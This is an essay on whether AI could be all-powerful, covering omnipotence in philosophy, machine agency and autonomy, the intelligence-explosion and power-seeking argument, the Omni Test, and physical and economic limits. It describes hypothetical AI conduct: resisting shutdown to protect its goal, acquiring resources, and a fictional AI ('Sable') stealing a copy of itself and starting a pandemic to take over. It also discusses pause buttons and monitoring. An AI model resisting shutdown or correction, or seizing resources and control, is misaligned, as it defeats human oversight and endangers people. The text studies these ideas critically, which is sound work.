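# The idea of all-powerful AI and its place in the ethics of machine agency

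## What it means to call an AI all-powerful

Some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) describe future systems, and occasionally present ones, as all-powerful or close to it. The description appears in warnings about human extinction, promises of an end to disease and famine, and comparisons of machines with gods. Many ethicists who write on machine agency, a machine's capacity to pursue goals by acting on its surroundings, think the description is both wrong and harmful. Whether they are right depends largely on what "all-powerful" means, and writers mean at least four different things by it.

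In *ASI as the New God*, Uyar (2024) uses the word "omnipotence" in connection with both a one-dollar pocket calculator and artificial superintelligence, a hypothetical system that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains. The calculator does one small job reliably. When it multiplies two five-digit numbers, nobody checks the answer by hand, even if the device has no brand name and its owner knows nothing about the chip inside. The superintelligence would supposedly do every job, and Uyar imagines people turning to it to feed the world, cure diseases, repair the climate and prevent wars. Theologians, who used the word first, mean something different from either.

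### Omnipotence before computers

Theologians ascribe omnipotence to God, and philosophers have long argued over whether the idea is consistent. The best-known puzzle is whether an omnipotent being could make a stone so massive that the being could not move it. If it could, there is a possible stone that it cannot move, and if it could not, there is a stone that it cannot make. Either way, there seems to be something it cannot do.

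One response is to say that an omnipotent agent can do anything, even bring about contradictions. Descartes seems to have held this view, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Omnipotence*, while Aquinas and Maimonides thought it incoherent. If an agent could bring about an impossible state of affairs, such as a shapeless cube, then that state of affairs would be possible, which is a contradiction. Nor can an agent bring it about that cubes have shapes, because they would have them whether or not anyone acted. A few philosophers, including Earl Conee, still defend the unrestricted version, but the standard view limits omnipotence to what is logically possible. This view answers the paradox of the stone, because "a stone that a being able to move any stone cannot move" is a contradictory description, and failing to make such a thing does not show a lack of power.

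Parts of this old debate apply well to machines. Suppose an agent could move a feather into any of infinitely many positions but could not shift a boulder. It would have infinitely many powers, but nobody would call it omnipotent, so a long list of abilities does not amount to unlimited power if they are all of one sort. The encyclopedia's entry also distinguishes power from ability, defining power as ability plus opportunity. By this definition, high intelligence gives an agent at most the ability. A brilliant program on a computer with no network connection, and with nobody willing to carry out its instructions, would have plenty of ability but very little power.

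Most versions of one argument about omnipotence conclude that there could be only one omnipotent agent. If one omnipotent agent tried to move a feather while another tried to keep it still, at least one of them would fail, but an omnipotent agent could not fail at either task. Several rival superintelligences would therefore each be less than omnipotent, however powerful they were.

### Four claims that share a word

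*Literal omnipotence* is the power to bring about anything that is logically possible. Uyar denies that a superintelligence could have this power, because conservation of mass would prevent it from creating a physical object out of nothing. Matter appearing from nothing is logically possible, so that one physical law is enough to rule out literal omnipotence.

*Near-unlimited power* is the claim that a real AI system could reach almost any goal and that no human opposition could stop it. Strong warnings about superintelligence depend on something like this claim. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics* summarises the reasoning that superintelligent systems might have preferences that conflict with the existence of humans, and that their superior intelligence would give them the power to end that existence. In 1965 the mathematician I. J.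 Good described an "ultraintelligent machine" that could design still better machines and leave human intelligence far behind, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom worked out the consequences in a 2014 book.

Calling an AI all-powerful implies both that it can overcome any human opposition and that it can do almost anything else, but the first can be true without the second. A system might defeat every human attempt to switch it off and yet fail at most other tasks, much as an epidemic can overwhelm a country's defences without having any other abilities. Forecasts of extinction assume only that AI can overcome human opposition, while forecasts that it will end poverty and disease assume a wide range of abilities but don't require it to defeat humans.

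*Perceived omnipotence* is people's belief that a system can do anything asked of it, whatever it can really do. Uyar describes a form of this as "technological omnipotence", which he defines as the "perceived maximal unlimited power of any technological device in a limited preset of actions". The calculator has it for arithmetic, but he wrote in June 2024 that chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini had yet to achieve it in most areas. He adds that the technological omnipotence of a superintelligence would be neither narrow nor limited, which seems inconsistent with the limited set of actions in his definition. Presumably he means that the set would grow to include everything people might ask for. He says the perception would still be mistaken, because a superintelligence "cannot possess" real unlimited power.

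The calculator is a slightly awkward example, though, because people who trust one think that it does not make mistakes, not that it is powerful. They are right about five-digit multiplication. Uyar is therefore describing something close to a belief in infallibility, which can be justified in a narrow domain without being justified in a wide one.

*Stipulated omnipotence* is unlimited power assumed for the sake of a safety test or thought experiment, with no claim that it will ever exist. The clearest case is the *Omni Test*, an entry on the Alignment Forum, a website for research on keeping advanced AI safe. In the test, programmers imagine that their AI suddenly knows every fact and can directly bring about any outcome. If its code would then lead to disaster, they should treat that as a bug, however unlikely the situation. The entry compares this to a rocket whose software would crash,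 and whose engines would explode, whenever four planets lined up. NASA's engineers would fix the program even if no such alignment was due for a hundred years, because the odd case exposes a general fault.

Programmers might plan to watch their system for sudden gains in ability and press a pause button if they see one. That plan works only if every gain is slow enough for a person to react. A design that passes the test would have the system itself detect the new ability and pause until a programmer approved its use. Likewise, a list of permitted kinds of plan is safer than a list of forbidden ones, because a system that suddenly gains thousands of strange new options will not take any of them until someone has added it to the list. Shielding the hardware from outside signals is still useful as a second line of defence. Programmers can take these precautions without believing that an AI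 could be omnipotent, and according to the entry, an advanced AI might never be able to use unlimited power safely.

Different findings would count against each claim.

| Sense | What it concerns | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Literal omnipotence | What a system can do, with logic as the only limit | One logically possible thing that the system cannot do |
| Near-unlimited power | What a system can do in the actual world, against human opponents | Obstacles that would block many of its goals, or a reliable way for people to stop it |
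| Perceived omnipotence | What people believe about a system | Evidence that people doubt the system, check its answers or recognise its limits |
| Stipulated omnipotence | An assumption inside a test | Reasons to think that the test leads to worse designs |

Showing that a superintelligence must obey the conservation of mass rules out only literal omnipotence, because a machine that obeys every law of physics might still outmanoeuvre every government. Even if a critic proved that no machine could have near-unlimited power, people might still believe in one, and Uyar's worry is about a belief that he takes to be false. There would also still be reason to run the Omni Test, though less than before, since part of its motive is that nobody can be extremely confident of an upper bound on an advanced system's power. Conversely, a survey in which every respondent distrusted AI would not be evidence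 of what AI can do.

### Agency, autonomy and responsibility

Agency differs from power. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, define agency as the capacity to act upon the world and upon or with other agents, and they treat it as a matter of degree. Their seven dimensions are representing the surroundings, having goals, attaching expected values to possible actions, choosing among those actions, planning, learning from the results, and doing all this more or less without outside control. A robot vacuum cleaner that maps a room and starts up when dust builds up ranks low on these dimensions, as does a sponge larva that swims toward light and finds a spot on a reef to settle. Both are agents to a small degree, but a closed door is enough to stop the vacuum cleaner. A program that only recognises handwritten digits does not usually count as an agent, and by the same reasoning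 neither does Uyar's calculator, so people can evidently place boundless trust in a device that has no goals.

An agent does not need a body either. One of Chai and Railton's examples is an assistant inside a pair of smart glasses that watches what the wearer does and explains the next step. The wearer does the physical work. The assistant has no effectors (mechanisms through which a controller acts on the physical world) of its own, and it depends on a person for the opportunity that turns its ability into power.

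"Autonomy" causes more confusion than "agency". In moral philosophy, an autonomous being sets the rules for its own conduct and can answer for it. *Criticizing Ethics According to Artificial Intelligence* (Spiegel, 2024) traces this sense to the Greek *nomos*, law. Engineers mean only that a program operates without a programmer having specified its every step, which is called computational autonomy. *Reframing AI Discourse* (Johnson and Verdicchio, 2017) explains this sense with a program that buys shares in the best company available. A program that prints the first hundred prime numbers also runs without human help, but its programmer fixed every step in advance. The share-buying program settles its course of action while it runs, using data from a server. If two companies tie for best, one version asks the user to choose, and another picks the first in alphabetical order or, in effect,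 tosses a coin. The second version is more autonomous, though picking the first company in the alphabet has little in common with a person's freedom to choose.

Computational autonomy makes machines harder to predict. Johnson and Verdicchio imagine a robot that roams a neighbourhood and waters whichever gardens are dry. Its owners know that it is watering somewhere, but they cannot say where because they lack its humidity readings. The robot is unpredictable but also rather feeble. According to Johnson and Verdicchio, the word "autonomous" nonetheless suggests to journalists and the public something out of human control.

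That account is a useful corrective, but the risk remains because a machine with no moral autonomy can still act in ways that its makers did not intend and cannot reverse. A driverless car has to avoid a collision too quickly to consult anyone, and Chai and Railton accept that its autonomy means giving up human control or oversight. They also cite AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess and Go by playing against itself and improved as its developers removed human input. Spiegel doubts that there is an absolute boundary between the automatic and the autonomous, since learning algorithms run much more independently than a coffee machine does.

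To be responsible for something, in the sense of deserving praise or blame, a person usually needs control, the ability to affect what happens, and foresight, or at least enough knowledge to have seen what might happen. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on AI ethics includes both in its account of full moral agency, calling foresight the "epistemic condition", and adds the ability to act on reasons and the capacity for suffering and joy. A machine can have purposes of a sort without meeting these conditions. Spiegel, following the philosopher Daniel Dennett, compares such machines to infants and complex animals, which have intentions although nobody holds them morally responsible.

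If the machine cannot be blamed, people must be, but computational autonomy weakens the control and foresight that would make blaming them fair. The owners of the garden robot neither steer it nor know where it is. Some philosophers conclude that AI opens a responsibility gap, a harm for which no human seems to have had enough control or foresight to deserve the blame. Others doubt that such gaps exist. Belief in near-unlimited power makes the gap look wider because no one controls an unstoppable machine, although someone did decide to build it and switch it on.

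### What ethicists object to

Ethicists and social scientists raise four objections to the picture of all-powerful AI: that it is false, that it excuses the people who build and use AI, that it breeds deference to machines, and that it distracts from present harms. Each objection needs its own argument, because a description can be false without doing harm, or true and still distract people from something more urgent. Showing that the picture is false, for example, does not show that anyone has escaped blame.

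The charge of falsehood applies most directly to near-unlimited power. Milton Mueller, a professor of public policy at Georgia Tech who has studied information technology policy for four decades, considers fears of extinction misplaced. He told the university that computer scientists concentrate on AI's mechanisms and are "not very good at placing it into a social and historical context". Evidence on this charge would come from physics and the theory of computation, the economics of building and running machines, and the record of what capable systems have managed to do against resistance. The record is the hardest of these to interpret because nobody has yet observed a superintelligence. Both sides bear a burden of proof. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's AI entry cites, reply that people who dismiss the danger are telling "survival stories"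 as speculative as the stories of destruction.

The charge that this language excuses people rests largely on Johnson and Verdicchio's work. They distinguish a computational artefact, which is the machine and its program, from an AI system, which also includes the people who launch, monitor and maintain the artefact and the institutions they work in. They call overlooking those people and institutions "sociotechnical blindness". Researchers can look for it in texts by counting how often a writer attributes a decision to the machine and how often to a company or an official. Those counts would show a habit of speech, but finding out whether the habit helps anyone escape responsibility requires experiments in which some participants read about a powerful machine and others about an ordinary one before both groups assign blame for the same accident. It also requires records of real cases that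 show who paid, apologised or lost a licence.

Uyar describes a loop in which people see a system succeed, come to think it is always right, and give it more authority, which strengthens the belief. Officials find this comfortable because they can leave hard choices to the machine. Uyar asks what would happen if a system that had already ended a world war named a hundred people to be killed for the good of future generations, and he fears politicians would conclude that it must know something. He offers no experiments, only parallels with gods whom people trusted because they fed, healed or protected them. These parallels make the loop imaginable but don't show that it is common. A proper test would give people the same advice with different descriptions of its source and record how often they follow it when it is wrong, since following good advice from a reliable machine is sensible, as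 it is with the calculator.

Such a test could also settle a disagreement among the critics. Uyar expects people who think a machine all-powerful to surrender their judgment to it. Johnson and Verdicchio expect talk of uncontrollable machines to frighten the public, perhaps so much that it impedes AI research. Fear and surrender would call for different remedies. How people respond may depend on whether the description appears in a warning or an advertisement.

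The charge of distraction concerns attention and money. Spiegel argues that people overestimate the danger of an armed AI that sets its own goals and wipes out humanity, while they massively underestimate what existing algorithms do through the loss of privacy, the spread of faked images and recordings, and social scoring (rating citizens by their behaviour). The AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* examines artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical system that matches or exceeds humans across most cognitive tasks. It describes the promise of transformative effects on society as central to the sales pitch for investment. Researchers can measure attention by counting newspaper articles, grants and hours of parliamentary debate. But interest in remote dangers and interest in present ones may rise together, so proving distraction requires evidence that interest in remote dangers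 reduced interest in present ones.

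## The argument that superior intelligence would bring near-unlimited power

The case for near-unlimited power is an argument in steps, and its parts appeared over about fifty years. I. J. Good supplied the beginning in 1965, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro the middle in 2008, and Nick Bostrom the end in 2014. Put together, it runs roughly like this:

1. People build a machine that surpasses them at all intellectual work. Designing machines is intellectual work, so the machine designs a better one or improves itself.
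2. The improved machine outperforms people at the skills that bring power, such as scientific research, persuasion, hacking and strategy.
3. Almost any goal gives the machine a reason to acquire resources and to avoid a shutdown.
4. Its lead grows into a decisive strategic advantage, Bostrom's term for a lead large enough to achieve complete world domination.

The four steps concern only power, so a machine with benevolent goals could take all of them. Forecasts of extinction also require the premise that the machine's goals will conflict with human survival. Research on alignment, which tries to get AI systems to pursue the goals their designers intend, is largely about whether that premise will hold. Some of the four steps have much better support than others.

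### From a better machine to powerful skills

*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because such a machine could also surpass people at designing machines, Good concluded that there would be an "intelligence explosion". He was hopeful about this, and opened the paper by claiming that the survival of man depends on building the machine early. He wrote that it would also be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. This safeguard is odd because people would be relying on the machine for the means of controlling it.

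Most of step 1 is deduction. A machine that surpasses every human at every intellectual activity also surpasses them at designing machines. But the word "explosion" also implies something about how large each improvement is compared with the last. If the first improvement adds ten points on some scale of ability and each later one adds half as much as the one before, the total gain never reaches twenty points. If each adds twice as much as the one before, the fifth alone adds 160. Good's definition doesn't settle which of these would happen.

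In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report in defence of worrying about AI, Carlsmith (2021) accepts that the feedback expected to drive an intelligence explosion could peter out, and that anyone who assumes an explosion has to justify it. A system might also need more computing hardware, more data, or real-world trials that it cannot speed up. In *Superintelligence 7*, a session of an online reading group on Bostrom's book, Katja Grace (2014) noted that people invest money to get more money and the result is steady growth, and asked why intelligence should behave differently. One participant replied that improving one's own mind is an entirely new field of investment, and that modern economic growth would look explosive to a premodern society. This analogy makes a sudden acceleration easier to imagine but does not show that one would happen.

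For step 2, Carlsmith requires less than Good did. His systems need to outperform the best humans only at some set of tasks that bring significant power in today's world. They must also make plans in pursuit of objectives and have what he calls strategic awareness. A system has this if it can work out, about as well as a person could, what would happen if it had more computing power or tried to stop people from turning it off, and uses the answers in its plans. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, makes plans but lacks strategic awareness because it models only the game.

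A group of simpler programs might have all three properties together. Carlsmith imagines a company that automates its chief executive's job. One program proposes business plans, another predicts what each would earn, another predicts whether a panel of human judges would call the plan legal and ethical, and another divides the chosen plan into tasks. Together the programs pursue the company's long-term earnings, though none does so alone. He estimated a chance of about 65 per cent that systems with all three properties would be possible and affordable to build before 2070.

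Those who argue that such skills would bring power usually appeal to the history of species. Bostrom, in *Superintelligence*, compares humanity's position with that of the gorillas, whose fate now depends more on humans than on gorillas, though he adds that humans have the advantage of making the first move. Carlsmith calls such comparisons "suggestive, but far from airtight". Chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice, yet they never controlled what happened to mice. A single human without tools or education would probably do worse than a chimpanzee in many environments, so culture and technology explain some of the power that the comparison attributes to intelligence. Chimpanzees also had no say in how humans turned out, whereas people will choose much of how they build and train their machines. The comparison is evidence, but it comes from one dominant species and fits several explanations.

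### Why almost any goal would do

Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, calls the tendencies in step 3 "drives" and says that they will be present "unless explicitly counteracted". In a talk that year, published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he explained them with a robot whose only goal is to win at chess. The robot can't win games once it is unplugged, so its goal gives it a reason to prevent the unplugging. More computers and energy would help it play, and its goal gives no weight to the people who already own them. A change of goal would be as bad for its chess as a shutdown, so it has a reason to prevent that too. Omohundro compares the robot to a sociopath obsessed with chess. Johnson and Verdicchio criticise this way of speaking because it leaves out the people who build and run the machine.

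He supports this with a theorem from economics. An agent might prefer Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. It could then drive from Chicago to New York, on to Memphis and back to Chicago, preferring each stop to the last, and end up where it started with less fuel. According to the expected utility theorem, an agent that avoids pointless losses of this kind must behave as if it assigned every outcome a number, called a utility, and chose the action with the highest expected utility. An action's expected utility is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability.

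Suppose the chess robot would win 1,000 more games if it stayed on, and each win is worth one point. Accepting a shutdown is worth nothing. An attempt to prevent the shutdown that works one time in ten is worth 100 points on average, so the robot makes the attempt. One way its designers could explicitly counteract this drive is by deducting more than 100 points for resisting.

However, the theorem does not specify which outcomes get the high numbers. A robot that valued only being switched off would satisfy it. The conclusion about resources therefore depends on a separate claim that most goals people might give a machine are easier to reach with more resources. Exceptions listed in LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* include the goals of using as few resources as possible and of being as unintelligent as possible. Omohundro lists three exceptions to the drive to preserve a goal. A system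 might value having a zero stored where its utility function should be. It might be short of memory and delete parts of its goal that it didn't expect to use. Or it might give itself a desire for revenge, even to its own detriment, and show this to rivals to deter them. These cases are unusual, so they do little to weaken a claim about most goals.

Carlsmith deliberately avoids relying on utility functions. He defends the connection between goals and power as an empirical claim about most advanced systems, and he accepts that it could fail. For example, a system that runs an electrical grid might wrongly send electricity to only one of two towns without trying to acquire computers or resist its operators. Training might produce systems that never consider seizing power as a means, which he says would be great news. He doubts that such systems will be easy to produce, because they would have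 to understand how power could help them but consistently leave that knowledge out of their plans.

One of the few experiments in Carlsmith's report is a game of hide-and-seek that OpenAI ran in a simulated world with movable blocks and ramps. OpenAI rewarded the hiders for staying out of sight and the seekers for seeing them, but gave neither side any reward for touching the objects. The hiders learned to shut themselves in a room by locking blocks in place. When the seekers started using a ramp to get in, the hiders learned to take the ramp first and lock it inside the room with them. So training can lead AI systems to seize resources even when nobody directly rewards them for it. But OpenAI was not trying to discourage this behavior, and Carlsmith thinks the experiment was probably meant to find out whether tool use would emerge. We can therefore learn little from the game about how hard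 it would be to counteract a drive to acquire resources.

People have goals too, but most don't try to take over the world. Carlsmith replies that their circumstances explain much of this. Few people devote their lives to founding a billion-dollar company, because the odds are poor and the work is hard, but most would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque. He has less to say against the objection, made by Steven Pinker among others, that human ambition is a product of evolution. Evolution involved no deliberate effort to remove the tendency, and designers who actively try to train it out might succeed.

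### How large a lead

A decisive strategic advantage depends on the opposition. The EA Forum's short reference entry *Decisive strategic advantage* describes a technology that would have let its owner dominate the world in the year 1000 but might not be enough today. Domination may also be much harder than destruction, since a ruler has to survive later attacks as well as win the first one.

One estimate in Grace's reading group was that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need to become about 10,000 times more productive to outcompete the rest of the world. One participant thought this figure too high, because a project could aim to match only the armies of the northern hemisphere, or could steal wealth instead of producing it. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, replied that even a 10,000-fold increase would give the team only a modest share of the world's output, and that a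 1,000-fold increase would leave it smaller than the world's militaries. He thought it more likely that others would confiscate a dominant firm's assets by force than that the firm would rob everyone else without serious consequences. He agreed with Bostrom that a very fast jump in ability could bring a decisive advantage, especially if it surprised most of the world, but otherwise saw little reason to think AI exceptional.

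The group also argued about the sixteenth century, when a few hundred Spaniards twice conquered an American empire of millions. Some participants pointed out that the invaders had spread diseases by accident, taken rulers hostage and gained large numbers of local allies. Daniel Kokotajlo answered some years later that an AI would have allies too, and might win by advising one side in a war between humans. This is a fair reply about allies, but it doesn't address the diseases, which were a matter of luck. Another suggested example was the brief period when only the United States had atomic bombs. Grace noted that the country was already a large fraction of the world, so the example is weak evidence of what a small group could do.

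Step 4 therefore has the weakest support of the four steps. It rests on disputed historical comparisons and on an assumption about how fast machines will improve, which step 1 does not settle.

### The 2025 version

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Nate Soares, its president, restated the argument for a general audience in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They claim that if any group builds a superintelligence with anything like current techniques, "everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die". *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025), a review of the book, explains their reasoning.

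Yudkowsky and Soares put much more weight than Good did on the builders' ignorance. Good thought that people would have to understand more about the brain, or about human thought, before they could design his machine, but Yudkowsky and Soares say that developers grow modern AI systems without understanding them. Engineers set up billions of numbers and let a simple procedure adjust them over months of training, and nobody can tell from the finished numbers how the system will behave. The book's version of step 3 also starts from training. Yudkowsky and Soares say that the chess program Stockfish "wants" to win only in the sense that it protects its pieces, sets traps and ends up winning. They expect any system trained to succeed at difficult tasks to want things in this sense, and they expect its wants to differ from what its makers intended.

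Step 2 rests partly on speed. Transistors switch billions of times a second, while even the fastest neurons fire only about a hundred times. *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, on the website for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, allows a generous thousand transistor operations, one after another, for each firing of a neuron, and a machine could still think 10,000 times faster than a person. The speeds of the components are well established, but the result applies only once somebody has found the right calculations for the machine to perform.

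Yudkowsky and Soares compare a war between humanity and a superintelligence to a cavalry regiment of 1825 facing a modern army. In their story, an AI called Sable steals a copy of itself, gets access to biological laboratories, starts a pandemic, improves itself and eventually builds microscopic factories that copy themselves. Kraus objects that intelligence is not the same as power, and that each of Sable's successes depends on getting past an obstacle that people could have strengthened, for example with better laboratory security or cheap AI models that monitor Sable's messages. In the story, the developers do no real safety testing, and nobody suspects an AI during years of plague. By the time a superintelligence exists, there may also be billions of other capable AI agents, some of which might oppose it. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that people wouldn't know how to keep those agents on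 their side, and that the agents might cooperate with one another and leave humans out.

Their confidence also depends on a sharp break between AI weak enough to study safely and AI strong enough to kill everyone. Adler's review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* explains that they believe people could solve alignment by trial and error, as they have solved other scientific problems, if they could survive the errors. Kraus replies that without a sharp break, each generation of AI could help make the next one safe. This is close to Christiano's 2014 point, since both the danger and the available remedies depend on how suddenly machines improve.

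### What defenders do not claim

Some people who warn about superintelligence do talk as if its power would have no limits, which is the view their critics attack. Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, expected it to be "something approaching absolute power", according to the *Superintelligence FAQ*. Heninger and Johnson (2023) observe in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* that discussions often assume practically unbounded power without saying so.

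The argument that AI could seize power doesn't depend on near-unlimited abilities, though. Carlsmith warns against confusing "better than human" with "arbitrarily capable", and he says we "shouldn't assume that all physically possible forms of competence" will be available to these systems. In his account, the success of an attempt to seize power depends on the system's abilities and the strength of its opposition, which will probably have advanced AI of its own. A system that outperforms the best individual workers might still lose to the best human organisations with the best technology. Yudkowsky and Soares think that machines could get near the limits set by physics. Even so, they say on their website that an AI "strongly superior to humans on one or two dimensions" might have enough for a decisive advantage.

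In *AI could defeat all of us combined*, an essay on his blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky argues that even AIs with only roughly human abilities could come to outnumber humans and control more resources, and would have the advantage if they coordinated against us. Carlsmith argues that humans would have lost their power, even if no single machine dominated the world, once many rival systems that people could not control ran most scientific and economic activity. He compares this to the position of chimpanzees, who have little influence over a world that no single human rules.

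These versions argue only that AI could overcome human opposition, which is half of the claim that it would have near-unlimited power. A critic who finds a limit on what AI can do must therefore also show that the limit would leave it too weak to defeat its opponents.

Not all defenders claim certainty. In 2021 Carlsmith put the chance of an existential catastrophe of this kind by 2070 at about 5 per cent, and in May 2022 he raised it to more than 10 per cent. According to Kraus, Yudkowsky once told a newspaper columnist that he had a 99.5 per cent chance of being killed by AI. People who accept much the same argument can differ this widely because its later steps depend so heavily on judgment.

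### The omnipotence test

The Omni Test, also mainly Yudkowsky's work, has programmers imagine their AI with unlimited knowledge and power. In *Omnipotence test for AI safety*, an entry last updated in 2016, he objects to any program that is harmless only because it is ignorant or weak, since its safety then depends on a guess about what it can't do.

His comparison with a rocket that explodes whenever four planets line up is inexact, because planets do eventually line up, but no machine will ever be able to bring about any outcome it likes. The test makes most sense as a way to avoid guessing how much power a machine will have, since a design that stays safe with unlimited power should also be safe with less.

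The same reasoning explains why Yudkowsky objects to relying on a pause button. If a system could misuse a new ability within a minute of gaining it, and the programmer on duty needs ten minutes to notice, the button is useless even if the ability is modest. Yudkowsky's alternative is for the system to detect the new ability and pause itself, so that nobody has to predict how fast abilities might grow.

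The difficulty then becomes detection, which Yudkowsky says "ought to be possible" without explaining how. OpenAI's hide-and-seek experiment suggests why it might be hard. The hiders could already move and lock objects, and they took the ramp by combining these two actions in a new way. A detector that checked only for new actions would have missed it.

Yudkowsky also applies the test to failed attempts. If a program searches for a way around its security measures and finds none, the design is still faulty, because the programmers have used computing power to look for ways to hurt themselves.

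Carlsmith doubts that there is always a clear answer to what a system would do with unlimited power. He does not think there is a single omnipotent version of himself, an "omnipotent Joe", and he is even less sure about an omnipotent Coca-Cola company or an omnipotent version of his mother's dog. He would rather ask what a system will do after a particular process of improvement, such as a certain kind of retraining. His standard for full alignment concerns the system with its actual abilities, in any situation that the laws of physics allow. He says a soldier can count as loyal without staying loyal through every kind of brain surgery. Asking about a particular process makes the question more definite, but programmers then have to know which improvements are coming.

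Christiano raised a different objection in the comments on Arbital's *Omnipotence test for AI safety*, another copy of the entry. He considered an AI made of many interacting parts, or a world with many AIs, in which one suddenly became omniscient while the others did not. In Carlsmith's automated company, for instance, the program that proposes plans might become so capable that it could find harmful plans that the less capable program predicting the judges' verdict would approve. Christiano agreed that it would be nice for a system to remain safe in such a case, but he thought this was an ambitious demand. He did not expect massive differences in power to develop during normal operation without being detected by the AI systems that design new AI systems. Whether to design for such differences therefore depends on how plausible they are. He also anticipated the reply that if a big enough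 gap would cause failure, nobody should trust the real gap to be small enough. He found this unconvincing where designers can say fairly precisely how small the gap must be.

Yudkowsky answered that a system is badly designed if it becomes unsafe when one part gets too far ahead of another. He said the system should detect the gap, and then limit the stronger part or shut itself down safely. He asked Christiano what mechanism would keep the system safe if the gap did open. Another reader pointed out that Christiano had said such a gap was unlikely, not that it would be safe, so Yudkowsky's question missed part of the objection.

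Yudkowsky's and Christiano's practical advice is more similar than their exchange suggests. Both positions depend on designers knowing how far ahead is too far for one part of a system. Without that threshold, designers can't apply Yudkowsky's safeguard, which limits a part that gets too far ahead, and Christiano loses his reason for trusting that the real gap will be small enough. If designers do know the threshold, the safeguard may be easy enough to add that it is worthwhile even if such a gap is unlikely.

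## Physical, computational and economic limits on what an AI could do

In *Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), an article in the *Journal of Cyber Policy*, Georgia Tech professor Milton Mueller argues that fears of extinction are misplaced. He thinks that people who expect a superintelligence to have near-unlimited power confuse calculating well with being able to act. Other critics appeal to physics, chaos theory or the theory of computation. The limits they describe are mostly real, but a limit can be so high that a machine could defeat every army on Earth without reaching it.

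### Mueller's three fallacies

Mueller blames the fear of AGI on fallacies of generality, anthropomorphism and omnipotence. The Internet Governance Project's *Did AGI Write This Paper* (2024) introduced an earlier white paper in which he described all three.

The fallacy of generality is to suppose that a machine could have an all-purpose intelligence like a person's. If ability is always specific to particular tasks, a machine that plays brilliant chess may be no closer to running a war. This is a problem for anyone who treats intelligence as a single quantity, but Carlsmith's version of the argument requires only the skills that bring power. In his example of the automated company, several narrower programs together have those skills.

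The fallacy of anthropomorphism is to attribute human desires, such as a wish to survive, to machines. Omohundro's chess robot is a partial answer, because it resists being unplugged without fearing death. Mueller's criticism is fair when applied to writers who assume that a clever machine would want to rule, but it doesn't refute those who try to derive the behaviour from a goal that people gave the machine.

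The fallacy of omnipotence is the belief that superior calculation would bring unlimited power. Of the three fallacies, it matters most here because it could undermine the argument even if Mueller were wrong about the other two. A machine with general intelligence and terrible goals would do little harm if it had no means of pursuing them.

### Intelligence without a supply chain

According to Mueller, intelligence gives a system power only if it comes with effectors, energy, inputs and supply chains. Suppose a program works out how to build a far better battery factory. To build it, the program needs land, machine tools, lithium and a grid connection, all of which somebody already owns. Its own computers also need electricity, cooling and spare parts. In the terms philosophers use for omnipotence, the program has the ability to build the factory, but other people control its opportunity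 to do so.

Mueller applies this to Bostrom's thought experiment in which a machine with the goal of making paperclips turns the whole world into paperclips. He replies that the marginal cost, the cost of making one more, would rise. The machine would use the cheapest steel first and then have to dig deeper, travel further or outbid other buyers. If every clip cost one cent, $1 million would pay for 100 million clips. If the cost of a clip rose by one cent for every million already made, $1 million would pay for only about 13 million, and $2 million for about 19 million.

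Rising costs would stop an ordinary company, because it compares the cost of the next paperclip with the price it can charge. A machine whose only goal was to make more paperclips would continue until it had nothing left to spend. Mueller's reply therefore gives good reason to expect the machine to slow down, but little reason to expect it to stop of its own accord. The calculation also assumes that the machine pays for what it takes and that its methods do not improve. Theft would change the costs, although stealing also gets more expensive once owners start to guard their property.

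He also points out that any AI would have to compete for steel and electricity with other systems that have different owners and goals. This is a serious objection to the idea that one machine would gain a decisive strategic advantage, but it gives less reassurance that people would stay in control. Carlsmith's worry includes a world of many rival systems that people cannot control, and in such a world people may lose the resources they need whichever system wins.

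An AI's dependence on people is also a weaker safeguard than it may seem. A dictator relies on farmers and soldiers who could bring him down by refusing to help, but each would have to refuse without knowing whether the others would. A company that earned most of its income from an AI system might find it similarly hard to cut off its electricity. Companies have commercial reasons to connect AI to machinery, bank accounts and laboratories, which would give it some of the opportunities that Mueller says it lacks.

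Still, Mueller is right that warnings about AI often skip over manufacturing. Anyone who describes a machine designing a weapon one day and having a million of them the next needs to explain who made the parts.

### What the laws of physics allow

Mueller also cites three physical limits on computation, named after Rolf Landauer and Jacob Bekenstein, both physicists, and Hans-Joachim Bremermann, a mathematician and biophysicist.

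| Limit | Formula | What it restricts |
|---|---|---|
| Landauer | E ≥ kT ln 2 | The energy E that a computer must give off as heat to erase one bit |
| Bremermann | rate ≤ mc²/h | The bits per second that a computer of mass m can process |
| Bekenstein | I ≤ 2πRE/(ħc ln 2) | The number of bits I that fit in a sphere of radius R containing energy E |

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, which relates temperature to energy, T is the temperature in kelvins, c is the speed of light, h is Planck's constant from quantum mechanics, and ħ is h divided by 2π.

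Landauer's limit is the easiest to apply. Before a computer erases a bit, the bit may be a 0 or a 1, and afterwards it is a 0 in either case. The computer has merged two possible states into one, and by the laws of thermodynamics the lost distinction has to reappear as disorder in the surroundings, which means heat. At 300 K, roughly room temperature, the minimum is

1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 300 × 0.693 ≈ 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit.

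A human brain runs on about 20 watts, or 20 joules a second. At 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules per erasure, a machine using the same power could perform about 7 × 10²¹ erasures a second.

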